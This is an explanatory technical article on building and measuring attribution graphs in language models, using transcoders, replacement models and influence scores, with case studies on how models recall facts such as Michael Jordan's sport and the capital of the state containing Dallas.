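# Attribution graphs for factual recall and for uncertain completions

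## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a language model arrived at its next token, usually a word or a piece of one, on a single prompt. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Its current form dates from March 2025, when Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model of the time.

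A language model will normally continue the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented surname, has the same grammar and first name, and should also be followed by the name of a sport. But a model's training text repeatedly links Michael Jordan to basketball and has no such link for Michael Batkin.

If the model retrieves "basketball" from an association stored in its weights, the graph for Jordan should contain a path from the name to the sport. The graph for Batkin should lack that path. In its place there might be a general push towards sports words, a preference for popular sports, or a move towards declining the question, any of which would show how the model responds without a stored fact. If this difference held across many facts, the shape of a graph might distinguish recall from guessing, and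 might also show something about how retrieval works. So far there have been few direct comparisons, and they cover small numbers of prompts.

By default, a graph shows only the units that were active on the prompt, but a unit can matter because it is inactive. Working with pairs of prompts also helps find such units. The Anthropic researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin, examining every unit that was active on at least one of the two.

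### Tokens, layers and features

A language model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidates:

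H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. It depends on how the probability is distributed among all the tokens, not only on the top probability. On the Jordan prompt, the entropy would be about 0.93 bits if the other 35% had all gone to "football" and about 2.73 bits if it had been spread evenly over 35 tokens.

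Each token of the prompt starts as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model adds to this list, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. A layer typically has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately, passing the numbers through a large set of simple nonlinear units called neurons. On the Jordan prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last word, "of", and only attention can move information computed at "Jordan" to that position.

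Neurons make poor nodes for an attribution graph because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the mixture into features, learned units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The match can be imperfect. For example, one of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

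### Transcoders and the replacement model

The second network is a transcoder. It takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, by way of a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. If x is the input, a the list of feature activations and ŷ the imitated output, then

a = JumpReLU(E x)

ŷ = D a

Here E, the encoder, is a matrix with one row for each feature, and each row is the direction in the input to which that feature responds. Applying the encoder to the input gives each feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU sets the pre-activation to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. D, the decoder, contains the vector that each active feature adds to the output. One term of the training loss penalises the squared difference between the imitated and the real output, and a second penalises feature activity, which keeps the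 number of active features small.

The sparse autoencoder, an older and better-known tool, also finds features, but it reconstructs the same activations it takes in, so it describes a state of the model. A transcoder replaces an MLP's computation, which lets researchers trace one feature's effect on another without calculating through the MLP's own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed this method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Anthropic's graphs extend their procedure.

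A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the imitated output at layer ℓ is a sum over everything up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. However, cross-layer transcoders need many more decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that training one with five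 million features for the 9B model takes about 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) have since released open training code in *CLT-Forge* and trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had ten million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had thirty million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer replacement model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly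 with less than 80% confidence.

Each prompt gets its own local replacement model. This model reuses the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors between steps) from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds to each imitated MLP output the difference between the original output and the imitation. Every activation and every logit then matches the original. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it is no evidence that the two models arrive at the answer in the same way.

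### From a prompt to a graph

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt. The software records which transcoder features are active at which position, along with their activations. It then subtracts each imitated MLP output from the real one and keeps the remainder. With attention patterns and normalisation frozen at their recorded values, the nodes of the graph are in place, and there are four types of them:

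1. Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
2. Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position where it is active.
3. Error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so nobody can trace back what produced them.
4. Output nodes, one for each candidate next token under study.

Edges run forward from the first three types to features and output nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

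A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight that connects it to the target. That weight is the amount by which the target's pre-activation would change for each unit of source activation if everything nonlinear in between stood still. To get it, the software combines the decoder vectors of s, the encoder vector of t, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) for the stretch of frozen model between them:

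w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t)

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads its input. J includes every route from the source's output to the target's input, both directly along the residual stream and across positions through attention heads. One backward pass from a target computes all of its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of targets rather than the number of source-target pairs. An embedding or error node has no separate activation, and its own vector replaces the decoder vector.

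The freezing is what makes the arithmetic exact. The residual stream is a sum of contributions. An attention head with a fixed pattern copies fixed proportions of what it finds, normalisation with a fixed denominator divides by a constant, and the encoder takes a weighted sum of what arrives. None of these steps makes one contribution depend on another. The total that reaches a feature therefore splits cleanly into the share of each source, and the pre-activation is the sum of the incoming edges:

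h(t) = Σ A(s→t)

Suppose a feature for basketball receives an edge of 1.0 from a "Michael Jordan" feature (activation 2, weight 0.5), 0.4 from the embedding of "sport" and −0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum, 1.1. The feature becomes active at 1.1 if its threshold is 0.8, but stays at zero and never appears in the graph if its threshold is 1.2. *Circuit Tracing* writes this sum with w alone, but the paper's definition of an edge requires multiplying each weight by the source activation. If the encoder has a constant bias term, as in the equations from Draye and colleagues, that constant is added to the sum.

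An edge is the source's activation multiplied by w, so a large edge can mean a strong connection or just a very active source. Edges also depend on the prompt. The part of w that passes directly through the residual stream depends only on the features' own vectors, apart from the frozen rescaling, but the part that passes through attention changes with the attention pattern. As a result, the same two features can have a strong edge in one graph and almost none in another.

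Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output nodes. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, still too many to take in, so researchers sort related features by hand into groups called supernodes. The diagrams in published papers show these supernodes, with only a handful of boxes and arrows. The Anthropic team tried to automate the sorting but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

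### A hypothesis about one prompt

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, as approximated by one replacement model, and both restrictions limit what it can show about factual recall. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion. It cannot directly show how models store facts in general, just as a trace of 57 + 39 doesn't give the general algorithm for addition. Supporting a general claim about recall requires many graphs and a way to combine them.

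The choice of replacement model affects the graph. In the Copenhagen example, the same model and prompt produced a seven-step path in the per-layer graph and hardly any path in the cross-layer graph. It isn't obvious which is closer to the truth. In the per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so if the original model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

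Attribution graphs may also miss the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show no helix. They show features that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. According to the review, this is because transcoder training rewards preserving information, regardless of its geometry.

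An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. It can be tested by changing a feature's activation in that model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, did this with Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Their graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. They multiplied the activations of those features by −4 and switched on California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original strength. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which shows that the model uses the intermediate step of representing the state on this prompt.

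In general, the match is looser. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

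### Open tools and the models they cover

Few people outside Anthropic could have drawn these graphs without the open-source library circuit-tracer. Anthropic says that two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and that Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and get a graph. In November 2025 the library supported Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

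The list has grown since. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) supplied interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. According to Decode Research's release notes, *circuit-tracer* has supported its transcoders since January 2026, for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Support for Llama 3 8B Instruct followed in April. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which comes from a fork of the project, also lists a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a new kind of graph on Neuronpedia for Qwen3 1.7B. The graph, developed by the OpenMOSS group, adds nodes for attention, including information on why one position draws on another, which the standard graph omits.

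For Gemma 3, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders with a skip connection, a linear bypass from the MLP's input to its output. Until a fix in mid-January 2026, the library ignored this bypass when it calculated error nodes, which made them too large. According to Decode Research, the bug affected graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 that used such transcoders. Researchers who reuse older graphs without checking the library version could mistake the bug's effect for a real difference in error nodes between models.

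### Three meanings of "uncertain"

"Certain" can mean three things when we say that a model is certain about Michael Jordan and uncertain about Michael Batkin. A prompt can fit any one of these meanings without fitting the others.

One condition is that the model has no stored fact to recall. This is a property of the weights and can't be determined from the output. Using an invented name is about the most reliable way to meet this condition, but the model may still guess confidently, with a narrow spread of next tokens. For example, if an invented name sounds Italian and the prompt asks for the person's mother tongue, the model may well answer "Italian" from the sound alone.

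Another is the spread itself, which entropy measures. A model can spread its probability widely even when it has the fact. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" only 44%, although the intervention shows that the model has the connection between the state and its capital. Next came "not" with 8% and "the" with 5%. These are mostly other ways of continuing the sentence, and only some of the remaining probability went to rival places such as "Fort" (presumably Fort Worth). The spread also affects how many output nodes the graph has, whether or not the model remembers the fact. By default, circuit-tracer includes enough output nodes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. A prompt with 96% on a single token gets one output node. The Dallas prompt gets all ten, because its five most likely tokens cover only about 65% and the next five, each no more likely than the fifth, can't bring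 the total to 95%.

Last, the answer may be wrong, which can only be judged against facts outside the model. A false association in the training text can produce a confident error through ordinary recall, and a model that answered "football" for every unknown athlete would often be right by luck. Ameisen and colleagues chose test tokens that their model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This selected for correct answers and a fairly wide spread of probability, but had little to do with stored facts, since one of the tokens is "luck" after "Good".

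With the Batkin prompt, the model almost certainly lacks the relevant fact, but the entropy of its output could be high or low. No completion can be scored as correct, because Michael Batkin plays no sport.

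## Measuring the shape of a graph

The graphs for Jordan and Batkin may each contain hundreds of nodes, which makes them hard to compare by eye. Researchers therefore reduce a graph to a few numbers, such as its node count, the average length of its paths, or how much a handful of features dominate. Most of these numbers depend on influence, an estimate of how much each node affects the output.

### Influence

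An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. A "Michael Jordan" feature with a small edge to the "basketball" output may still affect that output strongly if it activates other features with larger edges to it. Influence includes both direct and indirect effects.

Take a toy graph with one input x, three features f₁, f₂ and f₃, and one output y. Each feature receives its only edge from x, and the features' edges to y have weights of 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence in three steps:

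1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value. The edges into y become 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The edges into y become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each feature has a single incoming edge, which becomes 1 whatever its original weight.
3. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

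A contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The short form on the right works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The series also comes to an end, since edges in an attribution graph only run forward and no path can return to a node it has left.

In the toy example, the row of B for y contains 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the features. For x it contains 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, because all the paths start there. If we walk backwards from y, choosing each step at random in proportion to the edges in A, a node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. When a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the rows for those nodes, weighting each row by the probability of its token.

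The first step, taking absolute values, discards the sign of each edge, so f₃, which lowers the output, gets the same influence as f₂, which raises it. If the edge from f₃ were +0.2, the features' combined contribution to y would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 without any change in influence. The second step, normalising, discards the overall strength, so multiplying all three edges by ten would also leave influence unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative first step. This gives shares of 0.89, 0.11 and 0, and ignores suppression instead of counting it as support.

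A feature's influence in the graph partly predicts its effect in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Influence predicted the size of this change better than direct edges did, and direct edges did better than activations alone. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between graph influence and the measured effect was 0.72. Both tests compared only the sizes of effects, and both kept attention patterns frozen. Freezing them almost guarantees that direct effects will match, so the agreement on indirect effects is the informative part.

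A feature can be influential without carrying the fact in question. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of 49 other states. They suppressed features from the original state's graph and amplified features from the Dallas graph. When they chose features by concept, using the features' responses to related prompts, at least one variant of the swap succeeded for 40 of the 49 states. When they chose about 100 features per swap by influence alone, the swap succeeded for only 6. Presumably many of the most influential features help the model answer any question about a state capital.

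### Counts, density and layers

The number of nodes, which seems the most obvious measure of complexity, depends heavily on where pruning stops. By default, the circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues ranks nodes by influence and keeps those that account for 80% of the total, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 55 nodes with the 80% threshold and 236 with 95%. According to Birardi and Paulo, a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically yields 600 to 5,000 features. Hanna and colleagues also point out that the number of active features grows linearly with prompt length, so a four-token name will tend to produce a larger graph than a two-token name. A higher count could therefore come from more computation or from a longer name.

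Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. It is not very informative in an unpruned graph, because all features read from and write to the same residual stream and almost every permitted pair has some connection, however weak. In a pruned graph, density falls as the graph grows. For example, a graph with 50 nodes and 200 edges and a graph with 100 nodes and 400 edges both average four edges per node. But a forward-only graph with n nodes can have at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the first graph has a density of 0.16 and the second 0.08. Average degree, the number of edges per node, avoids this problem, though it still depends on the edge threshold.

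The layer profile is a histogram of the graph's features by layer, either counting each feature once or weighting it by influence. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular tokens, those in late layers mostly promote particular outputs, and more abstract features tend to lie in between. The profile can therefore show whether the model uses many middle-layer features to process a prompt or goes almost directly from tokens to outputs.

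However, a layer number is a poor guide to how many steps the model has taken. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless the model keeps amplifying it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that per-layer dictionaries (the sets of features that transcoders learn) can relearn a persistent feature at every layer. The same concept then adds to the histogram at each layer, whereas with a cross-layer transcoder it may appear only once, as with the Copenhagen features.

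### Path length, completeness and replacement

Average path length is the number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, averaged over all paths and weighted by their strength. If P(ℓ) is the influence that reaches the output from the tokens in at most ℓ steps, then

average path length = Σ ℓ × [P(ℓ) − P(ℓ−1)] / P(∞)

Every path in the toy graph has two steps, so the average path length is 2. If x also had a direct edge to y that made up half of y's input, half of the influence would arrive in one step and the average would be 1.5.

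Attention steps don't add to path length, because one edge can pass through several attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a story about visiting Aunt Sally that broke off after a second "Aunt". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" to the output. These are the shortest possible paths, but they omit the step in which the model finds the earlier "Aunt" and attends to the word after it. If a model retrieves facts largely through attention, its paths will look short for the same reason.

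Error nodes are the other gap in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation they leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces all the way back to tokens. On the backwards walk, it is the probability of ending at a token and not at an error node. The completeness score considers one step at a time:

completeness = Σ I(t) × [1 − e(t)] / Σ I(t)

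Here I(t) is the influence of node t, e(t) is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, and the sum runs over all nodes with inputs. An output node's influence is its probability.

If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 regardless of depth. The replacement score falls with every step, to 0.8² = 0.64 when all paths have two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when they have four. On a prompt whose next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length probably explains much of that difference.

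Errors also shorten the measured path length, because longer paths are more likely to hit one and drop out of the average. If half of the influence would take two steps and half would take four, the true average is 3, but with 20% error at each node the measured average is about 2.8. A prompt with large errors can therefore appear to have shorter paths than it actually does.

When only part of a graph is selected, the nodes left out count as errors, so the scores depend on the selection. On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person's selection of 21 features in five groups for the same prompt had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Neither score depends on whether the model knows the answer. A low score means that the dictionary fits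 the prompt poorly. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that in an attempted jailbreak with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### Concentrated and diffuse graphs

Concentration seems to be the measure closest to the difference between recall and guessing. A stored fact can be expected to work through a few strong features, and a guess to combine many weak ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between "decisive" features and a "diffuse combination" of weak ones. Its classifier of reasoning errors has the mean, maximum and standard deviation of influence among its inputs.

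A convenient summary is the effective number of features. If sᵢ is feature i's share of the total influence of all features, then

effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

The result is k when k features have equal shares, and it falls towards 1 as one feature's share approaches 1. In the toy example, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5, compared with 3 for three equal shares.

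If we split f₁ into four copies, each copy responds to the same input as f₁ and is just as active, but adds a quarter as much to the output. The four contributions add up to the original one, so the computation is unchanged. The shares are now 0.2 four times and 0.1 twice, and the effective number rises to 1 / 0.18, or about 5.6. By this measure, the graph was more concentrated than the graph with three equal features before the split and is far more diffuse after it.

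| Toy graph | Feature shares | Effective number | Features kept at 80% | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant feature | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Three equal features | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dominant feature split into four | 0.2 (four times), 0.1 (twice) | 5.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three features in a chain | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The 80% column gives the number of top-ranked features needed to reach the threshold when only the features are ranked. With so few nodes, small differences in the rule matter. For example, the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues stops before the running total exceeds the threshold, so it would keep two of the three equal features instead of all three.

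The last row of the table shows a graph in which x activates f₁, which activates f₂, which activates f₃, which activates y. All the influence passes through each feature, so the three features have equal shares, as they do when three features act in parallel. Concentration is therefore the same in both cases, but path length is greater for the chain.

A graph also looks more diffuse when the output probabilities are spread out. Suppose the model gives two sports 50% each, and each sport has three features of its own with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging over the two outputs gives two features with shares of 0.4 and four with shares of 0.05, so the effective number is about 3. That is twice the value for either output alone, although a single feature still dominates the path to each sport. Tracing back from one output at a time avoids this effect, and circuit-tracer lets users choose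 which outputs to trace.

### Hubs and inhibitory edges

Influence measures how much passes through a node on the way to the output, while hub measures describe the node's connections. The simplest hub measure is degree, the number of edges into or out of a node. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through the node. PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages, is the proportion of time a random walker spends at a node. The walker follows edges at random and occasionally jumps to a random node.

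*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses degree and PageRank, among other measures, to describe attribution graphs of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walker following the edges visits them. When all edges run forward, the walker tends to move towards the late layers, so nodes near the output score higher and prompt tokens, which have no incoming edges, score lowest. Reversing the edges gives a score closer to a node's influence on the output.

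A hub may serve the same function on every prompt of a given type. A feature for "this is a question about sport" could have many connections on both the Jordan and Batkin prompts without carrying any information about either man. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing families of prompts and leaving out the features that appear on all of them.

The share of inhibitory edges measures suppression, which can't be seen in influence because influence uses absolute values. Researchers therefore have to calculate the share from the signed weights. They can count edges or add up their weights, and the results can differ widely. In the toy example, one of the three edges into y is negative, so the inhibitory share is a third by count but only 10% by weight. A negative edge doesn't always work against the answer, since suppressing "football" can make "basketball" more likely.

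Even a graph with signed edges omits the most effective suppression. When other features push a feature below its threshold, it disappears from the graph, and so do the edges that suppressed it. A feature with a threshold of 1 and a positive input of 3 stays in the graph if the inhibition is 1.5, but drops out if it is 2.5. Stronger inhibition can therefore lower the measured share of inhibitory edges. This is a serious gap when comparing known and unknown names, because a model may answer only because something has suppressed its tendency to decline.

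### Feature splitting

The four identical copies in the toy example are artificial, because the sparsity penalty in training discourages exact duplicates. Something similar happens in real dictionaries when several more specific features represent one concept, which researchers call feature splitting.

Some split features are active together. In the graph for an invented name, the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features on the word "Digital" that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. In this graph, the group that promotes the letter D contains six features, while one of the groups that promote A contains only one. An effective number calculated from individual features would make D appear more diffuse than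 A.

Other split features are active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to be less general. This kind of splitting may barely affect the effective number on a single prompt, where only one or two of the variants are active. But it makes prompts harder to compare, because two graphs can have no "during" feature in common even though the model is doing much the same thing.

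How much splitting to expect depends on the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests splitting as one reason why fewer features passed its tests in a dictionary of 32,768 features than in one of 16,384. The dictionaries came from different models, so size was not the only difference. But the paper's algebra matches the toy example in that when a larger dictionary divides a concept between several features, each feature gets a scaled-down score.

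*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that features in Google's Gemma Scope transcoders that closely match a single neuron rarely split, although in one case two features matched the same neuron. In a model trained on molecules, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that over 80% of first-layer features reappeared almost unchanged in a dictionary twice the size. Neither result covers features for people or sports in a language model.

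Grouping features into supernodes can undo the splitting. Merging the four copies in the toy example brings the effective number back to 1.5. But the measured concentration then depends on a person's choices about grouping, such as whether three features all mean "Michael Jordan".

Whether a graph is "concentrated" or "diffuse" therefore depends on the dictionary of features, which could bias a comparison of known and invented names in either direction. Michael Jordan is famous enough to have his own feature, which would make his graph look concentrated. But a large dictionary might have separate features for Jordan the player, the celebrity and the brand, all active at once, which would make his graph look diffuse. Gemma 2 2B has cross-layer dictionaries with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, so researchers can at least check whether a difference between two prompts has the same direction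 in both.

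## The graph of a well-known fact

We need to know what the graph of a well-known fact contains before we can interpret a difference between known and invented names. Researchers knew some of its parts before March 2025 because they had already located factual recall in language models by other methods.

### A short history of locating facts

Meng et al. (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The researcher runs a model on a prompt about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then runs it again with enough noise added to the subject's tokens that the model no longer gives the answer. A third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run. If the answer returns, that state carried information needed to produce it. Friedman and Song (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit-Diff*. They also blocked either the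 MLPs or the attention heads at the subject's last token, and the two effects differed most in layers 3 to 10.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues (2023) described recall as a sequence of steps. Early MLP layers enrich the representation at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes. Later, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

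Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind then studied one kind of fact in detail, the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport. One part of a name rarely determines the sport, so the model has to combine the name's tokens before it can look up the person.

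The team replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for an athlete from another sport. Only a few components had much direct effect on the answer. They included attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name, and the most important of these heads was in layer 16. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

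By layer 6, the same classifier could identify the sport from the last name token with about 90% accuracy. It did almost as well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model seems to look up an athlete's sport whether or not the prompt requires it. Switching off attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm, because the model had already combined the tokens of the name and the MLP layers could do the lookup alone.

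This method isolates how the model chooses between sports. It doesn't show why the model names a sport at all, because anything that raises the scores of all sports equally cancels out when athletes are compared. The prompts began with an example about golf, and the team suspected that this example had that effect. An attribution graph traces back from a single answer, so it includes both what makes the model name a sport and what makes it choose that one.

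### Two paths to "basketball"

On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths to "basketball" in their 18-layer model. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates features for naming a sport, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and activates features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

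The Michael Jordan features and features for phrases like "sport of" also have direct edges to the "basketball" output. These edges pass through attention heads but no other MLP layer. This fits the athletes study, in which attention heads extract the sport directly from the name. A feature in layer 1 already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan", which fits the finding that the model combines the parts of a name very early.

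Some invented numbers show what each path contributes. Suppose the only possible continuations are "basketball", "football" and "the". The sport path adds 4 to the logits of both sports. The name path adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football", and "the" always has a logit of 2. The model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives these probabilities:

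| Active paths | "basketball" | "football" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Sport path only | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Name path only | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Without the name path, the model still names a sport but has no preference between basketball and football. Without the sport path, it prefers basketball to football but is just as likely to continue with "the". Removing either path roughly halves the probability of "basketball", so that drop doesn't show which path carries the stored fact.

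Ameisen and colleagues therefore also measured how suppressing one group of features affected the other. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups act through parallel paths. If the name features had activated the sport features in a chain, suppressing the name features would have suppressed the sport features too. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name path also lowered the logit substantially.

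The test does less to isolate the stored fact. The group that Ameisen and colleagues suppressed contains features for the pair "Michael Jordan", but also for the first name "Michael" and for other celebrities. Some of these features would probably be active for Michael Batkin too. The experiment also kept attention patterns fixed, so it couldn't show whether the suppression would have changed them.

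### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which seems to require two facts rather than the one needed for the Jordan prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

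The graph suggests that the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the "say a capital" features promote "Austin". A shortcut edge also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals when the Dallas features were inhibited, and gave completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

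The changed answers are better evidence than the changed features. In these experiments, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important check.

They then swapped the intermediate step by inhibiting the Texas features and activating California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although those that weren't US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly. Like the similar swap by Hanna and colleagues in Gemma 2 2B, this is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital.

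The swap gives less information about the shortcut. The Dallas features were still active and presumably still promoted Austin, but the injected California features outweighed them. A strong enough injection could do this even if the shortcut normally contributes a lot, so the result doesn't show how much of the original answer came from each route.

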